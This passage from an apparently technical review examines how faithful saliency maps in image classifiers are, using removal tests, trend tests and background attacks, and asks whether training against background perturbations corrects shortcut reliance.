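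In ROAR tests on three photograph datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by either of two common methods, input gradients and Integrated Gradients, lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Maps that averaged squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the low-ranked ones before retraining. All the maps then scored within a narrow range, probably because even a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy. Retraining makes the test of low-ranked pixels fairer, but the resulting scores differ too little to grade the maps well.

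Retraining also means that ROAR tests a new network instead of the original one. Suppose a classifier relies on the sea to recognise gulls, and a map correctly highlights the sea. ROAR removes the sea from every picture, the new network learns to use the birds, and accuracy stays high. The map then gets a bad grade even though it was correct for the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that when information is redundant, accuracy can stay high until all of it is removed.

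### Fills that are harder to detect

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the holes left by the removed pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task where the label is the side of the image that an object is on. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side, so the retrained network can still get the label right.

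To measure how much the holes reveal, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A ROAR score may therefore depend more on the shape of the holes than on the remaining pixels when a fixed fill makes the holes obvious.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

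$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where a pixel's neighbours are also missing, the method solves their equations together, and it adds a little noise to hide the regular pattern. Jaheen's mammography audit also filled in missing pixels by interpolation, and nearly all the maps in it ranked pixels in a useful order.

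Rong and colleagues ranked eight kinds of saliency map with two tests, one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other removing the least relevant first, and found that the rankings agreed much better after they changed the fill. With a fixed fill, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without, which means the rankings did not agree. Of the four maps they plotted, one came last in the first test and first in the second. With the new fill, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.58. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD skips it and needs less than 1% of the computing time.

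A correlation of about 0.6 still leaves considerable disagreement between the two tests. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be real, since a map could identify irrelevant pixels well without ordering the relevant ones well. However, all eight maps were variants of two methods, and agreement between the tests doesn't prove that either is right.

Both ROAR and ROAD also seem to favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed existing maps without using the network or the image, so the smoothing couldn't add information about the network. It still improved the score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 76 or 78 of 81 under ROAD, depending on the filter. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect under ROAR for a smoothed version of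 one of its own maps.

The cause is probably the shape of the region that a blurry map removes. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice used any information about a network, but removing scattered pixels leaves neighbouring ones that show much the same thing. A fair random baseline would therefore remove regions as compact as the map's, like an area-matched control.

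### Trend-based testing

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, object to removal tests altogether. They found that random selection often scores better than the explanation methods being tested, a problem they call random dominance. In one example, a network classified a piece of code as vulnerable with 100% confidence. Removing the 20% of words that either input gradients or Integrated Gradients ranked highest cut this confidence by about 72 percentage points, while removing a random 20% cut it by 88.

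They attribute the problem to images (or code) unlike anything in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a detector flagged 10% of the ordinary test images as unusual, 64% after they removed the top-ranked tenth of the pixels, and 99.99% when they kept only that tenth and made the rest black. Changing the low-ranked pixels led to far more flagged images because there were nine times as many of those pixels.

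He and colleagues propose to avoid removal and check whether a map follows a known trend. They have three tests:

- In the first, they train a network to give a chosen label whenever a small white square appears in the corner, and save copies of it along the way. As the network learns to respond to the square, the map should highlight more of it.
- In the second, they add the square to an image bit by bit. The map should highlight more of it as the probability of the chosen label rises.
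- The third needs no planted square. As training settles down and the loss changes less, the maps should change less too.

The score in each test is the correlation between the two trends. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests. Occlusion and a version of Integrated Gradients that averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image both averaged 0.71. He and colleagues count these among the most faithful methods.

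This seems to conflict with ROAR, where plain Integrated Gradients did worse than random. However, the studies used different data and tested different things. ROAR tests whether a map finds the pixels that any network would need for the label, while two of the trend tests check whether it finds a cue that this particular network has learned. The planted square is better evidence of what a network relies on, because the tester knows where the cue is and can see its effect on the output.

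A small white square is easy to highlight, though, and a map that finds it may still miss a large cue such as a sea. The correlation also ignores scale. A map that covers 1%, 2% and then 3% of the square as the probability rises in equal steps gets a perfect score, even if nearly all of its highlighted pixels are elsewhere. A map can also do well on the third test by stabilizing along with the network while highlighting the wrong pixels throughout.

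## What an attack outside the highlighted region says about the map

Suppose a saliency map for a scan highlights the lesion, and a tester changes the classifier's diagnosis by attacking only the rest of the scan. This result alone does not show that the map was wrong, because the classifier may not have been using the attacked pixels before the tester changed them.

A successful attack outside the highlighted region doesn't show that the map is wrong. The map describes the classifier's decision on the original scan, while the attack produces a different scan and a new decision. Such attacks also succeed so often that a success is weak evidence. If they work on 98% of images when the map is right and 99% when it is wrong, a success raises the probability that the map is wrong from 50% to only 50.3%. A failure would be stronger evidence, raising the probability that the map is right from 50%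 to about 67%.

### A correct map and a successful attack

The invented linear classifier from earlier, whose background contributed nothing, shows that an attack can succeed even when the map is correct. The table gives each region's total contribution to the margin before and after the 8/255 attack on the background.

| | Object | Background | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, original image | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
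| Contribution, attacked image | 3.00 | −3.54 | −0.54 |
| Share of the input gradient, either image | 25% | 75% | |

A map of these regional contributions correctly attributes the original label entirely to the object. The map is still correct for the original image after the attack changes the label by perturbing the background, because the evidence against the original label appears only in the attacked image.

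An input-gradient map of the same classifier, by contrast, is flat because every weight has the same size. The background gets 75% of the total only because it covers 75% of the picture. This map is also correct, because it shows sensitivity rather than contribution. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the distinction with a picture of a car. A contribution map should explain what makes the image a car, while a sensitivity map explains what would make it more or less of a car.

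*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a partly hidden rooster. A sensitivity map can highlight the pixels covering the bird even though they did nothing to produce the label, because changing them in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the score for "rooster".

In a deep network, sensitivity also varies from image to image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a small change to a picture can greatly alter its saliency map while the predicted label stays the same. They point out that each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, so the difference between maps doesn't make the mapping method wrong.

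### Evidence that the attack adds

An attack can change the label without changing the score that the map explains. In the first section's bird example, the waterbird logit was 2.0 and the landbird logit was 0.5. An attack that raises the landbird logit to 2.5 changes the label but may leave the waterbird logit at 2.0. A Grad-CAM map for "waterbird" explains only the waterbird logit, so an attack that leaves that logit unchanged gives no reason to doubt the map. If the attack instead lowers the waterbird logit to 0, the map is worth checking more closely.

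Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They divide an attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and undo the attack in one square at a time. For square $i$, they record how far the true label's logit recovers ($d_{0,i}$) and how far the logit of the attacker's chosen label falls ($d_{t,i}$), and then compute

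$$r_i = \log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

If $r_i$ is above 1, the change in that square mainly promotes the new label, affecting it at least twice as much as the old one. If $r_i$ is below −1, the change mainly suppresses the old label. In one example, the attack changed the classifier's label from "badger" to "computer", and most squares promoted the new label. Xu and colleagues attacked whole images, but the measurement would work just as well for a masked attack.

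Suppression still wouldn't prove that the background had supported the old label, as the linear example shows. Promotion is easier to interpret, since a map of the old label wouldn't be expected to highlight new evidence for a different label.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) examined whether a perturbation itself contains features that a network recognizes. They gave a VGG19 network a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the logits for each. When the perturbation was designed to make the network classify any image as "sea lion", the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. The perturbation evidently carried its own sea lion features, which no map of the original photograph could have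 shown.

By contrast, a perturbation tailored to the one photograph looked like noise to the network on its own, and the sum of the two still resembled the photograph more than the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with the image. Most of the masked attacks in this report are tailored in this way, so it may be impossible to say how much of the new evidence came from the attack and how much from the image content underneath. The main comparison also uses only one photograph, and the perturbations covered all of it.

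### Four cases

The table shows four possible results when the tester changes pixels outside the annotated lesion and the map highlights either the lesion or something else. The tempting inference concerns only one of these results.

| Map highlights | Label | Explanations left open | Tests that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lesion | changes | The change added evidence for another label. Or the classifier also relies on the surroundings, and the map missed this. Or the surroundings are sensitive but contributed nothing. | Check which logit moved. Recompute the map on the altered image, for both labels. Fill the surroundings with ordinary tissue instead of attacking them. |
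| the lesion | stays | The classifier relies on the lesion. Or the lesion and the surroundings are each enough. Or the change left a cue in place. Or the map marks conspicuous spots whatever the classifier uses. | Fill in the lesion, and same-shaped regions elsewhere for comparison. Try a different kind of change. Recompute the map with random weights in the network. |
| other pixels | changes | The classifier relies on the highlighted pixels. Or they are sensitive but contributed little. Or the change made the whole image unfamiliar, or cut into the lesion's edge. | Replace only the highlighted pixels, then an equal area that is neither highlighted nor lesion. Enlarge the mask around the lesion. |
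| other pixels | stays | The map is wrong, and the classifier relies on the lesion. Or the highlighted cue survived the change. Or either region is enough. | Fill in the lesion. Replace the highlighted pixels with content typical of another label. Do both at once. |

Both the classifier and the map may be flawed even when the result matches the second row. Suppose a skin classifier outputs "melanoma" if it finds either a dark, ragged lesion or a ruler, and a picture has both. Removing the ruler doesn't change the label, so a map that highlights only the lesion seems complete. But the classifier would also label a harmless mole "melanoma" if there were a ruler beside it. Filling in the lesion while leaving the ruler exposes the problem, because the label still doesn't change.

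People are most likely to blame the classifier for the result in the third row. Sometimes they will be right, but a sensitivity map can also highlight background that didn't help the classification. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) found large sensitivity on the empty street in a photograph of a scooter, although these pixels hardly indicate a scooter. An attack on the street might well succeed and seem to confirm the map, but it would show only that the network is sensitive there. Replacing the street with another ordinary surface would be a better test of whether the street had helped the network recognize the scooter.

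### Recomputing the map on the altered image

Recomputing the map should help most in the first row. If the map for the new label highlights the altered pixels, the attack probably added evidence for that label there.

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, tried this in a setting where the cause was known. They pasted an optimised patch into the top left corner of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, where it usually did not overlap the main object. The patch covered 8.2% of the picture and made VGG19 predict the chosen wrong label in 99.98% of cases. They then computed a Grad-CAM map for the wrong label. On average, 76.26% of the map's saliency fell inside the patch, compared with 8.2% for a uniform map. Grad-CAM usually identified the cause of the new label, which a map of the original photograph could not have done.

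A map can also fail to highlight a patch that must have caused the change in prediction, so even if a recomputed map highlights something else, the altered pixels may still have caused the change.

Karmon and colleagues got a less clear result with the smaller corner patches from *LaVAN*. One patch had made Inception v3 label a killer whale as a baseball. They took repeated gradient steps away from "baseball" until the label changed, and recorded which pixels these steps altered. The steps altered pixels outside the patch at least as much as those inside it. In two other pictures, where the wrong labels were "iPod" and "tree frog", the steps changed little inside the patch.

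The baseball result is weaker evidence against the map than the iPod and tree frog cases. Karmon and colleagues show pictures of the map but don't report what share of the activity fell inside the patch. The patch covered only 2% of the image, so if half of the activity fell inside it, a pixel there was still about 49 times as active, on average, as a pixel elsewhere. One possible explanation for the iPod and tree frog cases is that accumulated gradients show where a further change would undo the label, which need not be where the attack caused it. But the two studies also used different networks and patches, so the kind of map may not explain all of the difference between their results.

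A tester who recomputes a map also needs a control, because maps can change without an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8/255. For each of the three kinds of map they tried, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. If a map changes after an attack, the tester should check how much it changes after a random change of the same size to the same pixels.

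A small patch also has an advantage over a masked attack on the whole background, because it narrows down where the cause of the prediction could be. Subramanya and colleagues note that when an attack covers the whole image, an odd-looking map doesn't necessarily show that the method is wrong, since the cause could be anywhere. A masked attack that can change 80% of the image has nearly the same problem.

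### Maps on the object without reliance on the object

The RIVAL10 study shows why the table separates the map's position from the classifier's response. Moayeri and colleagues used noise to measure each network's relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), then checked how well Grad-CAM maps matched human-drawn outlines of the objects. They measured how much the pixels with a saliency of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, overlapped with the object. The main comparison covered 17 networks.

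Average overlap was similar across the networks, despite large differences in RFS. Moayeri and colleagues tried four other measures of alignment, and these didn't separate the networks consistently either. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, but their maps aligned well with the objects. DeiTs, which are transformers trained with heavy augmentation, also had well-aligned maps, but their RFS was much lower than that of ordinary vision transformers (ViTs), whose alignment was generally poorer. Someone who chose between DeiTs and ViTs by their heat maps would therefore pick the group that was more sensitive to background noise.

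Alignment varied more between classes than between networks, but the choice of measure could affect the comparison between classes too. One measure takes the most salient pixels that together hold 75% of the total saliency and computes how much of the object they cover. Birds and ships scored well on it, although background noise often hurt classification of these two classes badly. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the measure favours small objects. A map that spreads over both the object and the background would also score well.

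The result shows that checking whether a map falls on the object is a poor substitute for a noise test. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM was wrong about any of these networks, because RFS measures the response to noise and Grad-CAM estimates which feature maps supported a label, so the two could disagree even if both were accurate. Grad-CAM maps for transformers are also much patchier than those for ResNets, so overlap is a doubtful way to compare the two families.

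### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Training can move a map onto the lesion without making it more faithful. The October 2026 brain scan study by Akter and colleagues tested this with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). CGC adds a training penalty that encourages the heat map of a flipped scan to match the flipped map of the original more closely than it matches the maps of other scans. The method never uses the tumour outlines.

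Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without CGC to distinguish meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumours. The dataset has 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They split it into five parts and kept each patient's scans in the same part. The table shows averages over the five test sets.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Maps whose peak falls inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
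| Share of total saliency inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

(Region removal works like deletion, but it divides each scan into 70 patches of similar pixels and removes whole patches.)

Both localisation measures improved in all three classes. Of the faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation shouldn't count as better faithfulness.

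Their figures support an even simpler reading, that faithfulness didn't change. Insertion minus deletion, the combined score from the previous section, is 0.37 for both networks. If CGC merely made the network keep a higher probability for its label on partly filled scans, the insertion and deletion areas would rise by about the same amount, whatever the map highlighted. The changes of 0.05 are also smaller than the standard deviations across the five test sets, which were 0.06 to 0.07. The peak measure rose by 8.78 points, more than its standard deviations of about 4.

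The results for each class give another reason for caution about the removal scores. The ordinary network's maps for pituitary tumours rarely peaked inside the tumour, yet they had by far the best deletion area of the three classes (0.07) and the worst insertion area (0.43). Meningiomas had the worst deletion area (0.69) and the best insertion area (0.96). A network that tends to label a mostly blank scan "meningioma" would produce this whole pattern with any map, so the deletion score for pituitary tumours may not mean that the maps had found evidence outside the tumour. Ranking the pixels at random would have shown whether this network has that tendency, but the study didn't include such a test.

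### A dataset where the tumour is optional

A map that highlights a region outside the tumour is quite plausible for these scans. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) showed that a classifier can identify the tumour type in this dataset with high accuracy even without information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to how radiologists chose which slices of each brain to include. For instance, a slice that shows a pituitary tumour must pass through the area around the pituitary gland at the base of the brain.

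Li and Oluwadare tested 44 networks that had already trained on whole scans from the same dataset in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (November 2026). Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the three classes) was about 0.80 to 0.93 when the networks saw only the pixels outside the tumour, and 0.36 to 0.48 when they saw only the tumour. Guessing would give 0.33.

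The first range is good evidence that the surroundings are usually enough for these networks to classify a scan, but the second is much weaker evidence that the tumour is useless to them. Hiding the surroundings removes most of the scan, and Li and Oluwadare warn that the resulting images differ greatly from those the networks were trained on. Blanking out the tumour may also leave a hole that reveals the tumour's position and shape. As a control, Li and Oluwadare tested scans with the hole in a different place, but they don't report separate scores for those scans.

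Suppose a network recognises pituitary tumours mainly by the surrounding anatomy. A faithful map would highlight that anatomy and score badly on localisation. If CGC training moved the map onto the tumour while the network still used the anatomy, localisation would improve but the map would become less faithful. CGC may instead have made the network rely more on the tumour, in which case the new maps would highlight it faithfully. Filling in the tumour for both networks, and same-shaped regions elsewhere as in the mammography audit, would help show which happened.

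### Claims that an outside attack can support

A masked attack can support a claim about a sensitivity map if the tester compares rankings on the same network, with the same images and the same number of open pixels. The robustness scores of Hsieh and colleagues, for example, show that the input gradient is better than chance at finding the pixels where their ResNet is sensitive to small, optimised changes. They don't show that those pixels produced the original labels or lie on the object.

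The attack can also be evidence against a sensitivity map. If attackers repeatedly need a smaller change in the low-ranked pixels than in an equal number of top-ranked ones, the map does not highlight the most sensitive region.

A correct contribution map can fail this comparison, as one did when the linear classifier's background weights were doubled, so contribution maps need a different test. The tester should replace the low-ranked pixels in many images with ordinary content that favours no particular label, and compare the effect with that of replacing other regions of the same size and shape. If replacing the low-ranked pixels repeatedly has the larger effect, the map has missed something the classifier uses.

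## Whether training against background perturbations corrects reliance

Developers can try to fix a classifier that fails a background test by perturbing the backgrounds of its training images, keeping the correct labels, and training until it passes. Researchers have done this with both attacks and noise, and their classifiers do better on the test. But the classifiers may have learned only to cope with the perturbation, rather than to rely more on the object.

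### Localized adversarial training

Rothberg and colleagues turned their 2019 background attack into a training method, which they call localized adversarial training. It treats each small batch of training images as follows:

1. Run PGD on each whole image to raise the current network's loss.
2. Make a matrix the size of the image, with the budget $\epsilon$ at every pixel that may change and 0 everywhere else.
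3. Clip the attacked image so that no pixel differs from the original by more than its entry in the matrix. This restores the protected pixels.
4. Train the network to give the altered images their correct labels.

The network changes after every batch, so the method computes new attacks for each one. Rothberg and colleagues again protected the middle of the image, and used 100 PGD steps with $\epsilon = 0.3$. For each dataset, they trained one small network on unaltered images, one on whole-image attacks and one on background attacks. The table shows each network's loss (lower is better).

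| Trained on | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, background attack | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, background attack | CIFAR-10, whole-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.0414 | 61.80 | 0.2144 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Whole-image attacks | 0.0579 | 0.21 | 0.4049 | 0.52 | 2.34 |
| Background attacks | 0.0396 | 0.23 | 0.2109 | 0.23 | 45.37 |

On unaltered images, training on background attacks lowered the loss by 4.35% on MNIST and 1.63% on CIFAR-10. These improvements are in loss rather than accuracy, and with one network per condition they could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that this training did no visible harm on unaltered images, whereas training on whole-image attacks raised the loss by 40% on MNIST and 89% on CIFAR-10.

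The MNIST result also shows that resistance to an attack can be weak evidence about reliance. Training cut the loss under the background attack from 61.80 to 0.23, even though MNIST backgrounds contain hardly any cues to unlearn.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect more from this method than from ordinary adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues explained that when an attacker can change the whole image, a network can gain robustness by splitting its weight between the bird and the water behind it. If the attacker can change only the background, any weight on the water just makes the network easier to fool, so the network performs best under attack when it ignores the water. But this applies only to cues that the attack can alter. A faint perturbation can't turn a sea into a forest, so the training should do little to reduce the network's reliance on the sea.

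### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues trained with random noise instead of attacks. Their objective, Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), is to find the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss when noise covers everything outside the core region:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,c,\,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\;\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1 - c)),\; y\big)$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, $z$ is Gaussian noise, $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is the loss. For an image with no known core region, the mask can be 1 everywhere, so that no noise is added and the objective becomes the ordinary training loss.

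Averaging over every possible noise pattern is impractical, so Singla and colleagues drew one pattern per image. They found that networks "overfit to noise in the non-core regions", which lowered accuracy on clean images. Leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches, for instance half, gave a better compromise.

They also tried a penalty on the input gradient outside the core region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sal}} = \big\|(1 - c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big\|^2$$

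Training against background perturbations discourages the network from reacting to faint changes in the background. The networks tested were ResNet-50s trained on about 1.05 million images from Salient ImageNet-1M, without data augmentation. The table shows averages over four training runs and the spread between runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
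| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise on random batches | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

Training with noise alone gave uneven results and raised RCS by less than the spread between runs. The combination did clearly better. Background noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22 points, but lowered accuracy by only 11 points in the network trained with the combination, which lost no accuracy on clean images.

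Singla and colleagues present this as progress towards models that rely mainly on core features, but RCS can also rise without any change in how a network uses the background of a clean photograph. Suppose the network learns to detect noise and discount whatever it covers. It will keep its label when noise covers the background, which raises core accuracy, and lose its label more often when noise covers the object, which lowers spurious accuracy. Both changes raise RCS, but a clean photograph has no noise, so the network can still use all of its background.

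Mixing in clean batches protects clean accuracy, but it also lets a network learn one rule for noisy images and another for clean ones. The overfitting hints that networks treat noisy images as a separate kind of picture. Nobody has shown that the CoRM networks learn separate rules, but their scores can't rule it out.

The gradient penalty applies to clean images too, so it should make this harder, but it controls only the response to small changes. In the invented gull picture, the water has a gradient of zero and would incur no penalty, although the label depends on it. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show the same problem in a trained network. Their toy task has two inputs, one of which is a shortcut. With the penalty, small changes to the shortcut had no effect near any training point, but larger changes still altered the label.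 The problem went away only when they also forced the whole network to be very smooth, which can cost accuracy. (The brain scan study in the previous section had a similar outcome, since training on the heat maps moved them towards the tumour without making them more faithful.)

### Sparing the salient pixels

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, also confine training attacks to the less important pixels, but they do so to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes. One explanation for this loss is that adversarial training destroys fragile features that help predict the label. Redgrave and Czajka reasoned that if the attack spares the salient pixels, the network can keep the fragile features there.

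Their method computes an ordinary PGD perturbation, multiplies it by $1 - M$, where the mask $M$ is 1 at salient pixels, and trains on the result. They used human outlines as masks for a dataset of 200 bird species. For all their datasets, they also made synthetic masks from a separate, adversarially trained network by keeping the fewest pixel values that together held at least half of its input gradient.

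The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the birds, averaged over five runs. All the adversarial methods trained with a budget of 8/255. The test attacks could change any pixel.

| Training | Clean | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Whole-image attacks | 34.6% | 27.8% | 4.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training (uses the mildest attacks that work) | 53.2% | 44.0% | 5.6% |
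| PART (weakens attacks on unimportant pixels) | 46.7% | 38.0% | 4.2% |
| Salient pixels spared, human outlines | 52.3% | 42.7% | 5.0% |
| Salient pixels spared, synthetic masks | 57.2% | 44.0% | 1.6% |

With synthetic masks, the method had the best clean accuracy of any adversarial training method on every dataset and network that Redgrave and Czajka tried. With human outlines, its clean accuracy on the bird images was slightly below that of friendly adversarial training. Results against strong attacks were mixed. On CIFAR-10, under attacks of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the method was 35.1% accurate, compared with 28.4% when trained on whole-image attacks. For a larger network, accuracy was lower with the method, at 36.5% compared with 45.5%.

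The gain in clean accuracy may not mean that the networks learned to use the bird. PART does nearly the opposite, weakening the attack on pixels outside the important regions, and it also raised clean accuracy on the birds, from 34.6% to 46.7%. Part of the gain in both cases probably comes from training against weaker attacks, regardless of which pixels are spared. Sparing an equal number of random pixels would show how much, but the comparison didn't include that control.

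Redgrave and Czajka point out that the synthetic masks can include things outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. A feeder predicts the label "hummingbird" well in photographs from the same collection, so leaving it unperturbed during training could raise clean accuracy by preserving a shortcut. That may be one reason the synthetic masks beat the human outlines on clean images.

### Training on the test

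The main objection is that a network can learn to ignore one kind of perturbation and still rely on the background. A good score on a test that uses the same kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence that training has corrected the reliance. The mean-colour classifier described earlier relies only on the background but already withstands noise, so training it with noise would hardly change it.

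Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. Suppose that $D$ background inputs all equal the correct answer $y$ in training, while one object input equals $y$ plus an error with variance $1/K$. Training adds noise of variance 1 to every background input. The fitted weights are

$$w_{\mathrm{object}} = \frac{K}{D + K}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{each\ background\ input}} = \frac{1}{D + K}$$

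With $K = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the object gets 1% of the total weight and the background 99%. Each noisy background input is less reliable than the object, but averaging a thousand of them removes nearly all the noise, so the model learns to do that and still relies on the background. If the background later stops matching the label, the predictions will mostly follow the background.

Heo and colleagues also trained real networks and tested them on images changed in ways that differ from the training noise. In their first dataset, Decoy-MNIST, each training image has a digit next to a decoy of equal size whose colour indicates the label. In the test images, the decoy's colour matches a different digit. The second dataset contains images of healthy and diseased leaves, and the test images have the background replaced by the average colour. In the third, half of the harmless skin lesions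 and none of the cancers have a colourful patch beside them, so a network that relies on the patch does badly on harmless lesions without one. The table shows accuracy on the worst class or group.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Noise on the irrelevant region | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Gradient penalty there | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
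| PGD attacks there | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD attacks and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Noise training barely helped on Decoy-MNIST, where every pixel of the decoy carries the same cue, as in the proof, and it didn't help on the skin lesions. It did help on the leaves, even though the test used a fill instead of noise. Heo and colleagues suspect that noise destroyed the background cues there because they were "spiky or unstable". The objection therefore holds only for some cues, and broad, uniform ones like a stretch of sea are probably among the hardest to remove by training with noise.

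These results don't settle how well CoRM works, because Heo and colleagues never combined noise with the gradient penalty. Adding the penalty to PGD attacks made a large difference on Decoy-MNIST, and it might do the same for noise.

Attack training did better than noise, but on Decoy-MNIST it needed a large budget. Average accuracy was 67.6% with a budget of 3 per input but only 19.1% with a budget of 0.1, slightly above the 15.1% from ordinary training. Choosing the budget was also easier than it would be in practice, because Heo and colleagues picked their settings on validation images whose decoys had been switched in the same way as in the test. A developer who doesn't know how the background will change wouldn't have such images.

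In a further test on the skin images, a network that had learned to withstand attacks on a cue still relied on it. The PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.0% of the harmless lesions with a patch. When Heo and colleagues filled the patch with its average colour, accuracy fell to 62.2%, close to the network's 65.4% on harmless lesions that never had a patch. The patch therefore apparently accounted for most of the difference between the two groups of lesions, though the result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Accuracy fell only to 81.6% for another network, which was trained on a guaranteed bound on the loss that covers every change within the budget instead of the single one that PGD finds.

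### Testing with a perturbation held out of training

None of the three training methods described first was tested this way. Rothberg and colleagues used ordinary test images and attacks, Singla and colleagues used the same kind of Gaussian noise as in training, and Redgrave and Czajka used attacks on the whole image. None of the three groups reports results on swapped backgrounds or on photographs from a new source.

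The missing test for CoRM is to compare the BG-Gaps of the ordinary and CoRM-trained networks on ImageNet-9, which would take little compute. A clearly smaller gap for the CoRM networks would be good evidence that training had changed how they use backgrounds. If the gaps were equal, most of the 12-point gain in core accuracy would seem to come from better handling of noise.

To test whether training corrects reliance, the held-out perturbation has to remove something that the training perturbation leaves in place. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PGD attacks outside the core region for six ImageNet classes, then tested it with random noise, which it had not seen in training. RCS rose from 0.479 to 0.587, and to 0.650 with the gradient penalty. This is encouraging, but swapping the background would be a harder test.

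Developers can also train on images with replaced backgrounds. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) fills the background with random values, shuffled pixels or scenery from other classes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* picks a type of background at random for each object, so that the background no longer predicts the label. Replacing backgrounds targets the cue more directly than noise does, but the classifier has then seen swapped backgrounds in training, so ordinary photographs of objects in unusual places would be a better test than more swaps.

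Even a network that passes a held-out background test may have come to rely on another shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the type of car 95% of the time. One method used background labels to give more weight to the groups of images on which the network did worst. This reduced the accuracy drop caused by an unusual background from 14.6 points to 4.2, but increased the drop caused by an unusual second object from 11.3 points to 26.9. When both were unusual, the drop shrank from 68.5 points to 56.5, so the training helped overall, but far less than the background test alone would suggest.

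Li and colleagues report a similar trade-off on ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Training on varied backgrounds reduced the BG-Gap from 5.19 to 4.67 points, while the gain in carton accuracy from adding a watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that increase is only three pictures, and the car dataset is much stronger evidence.
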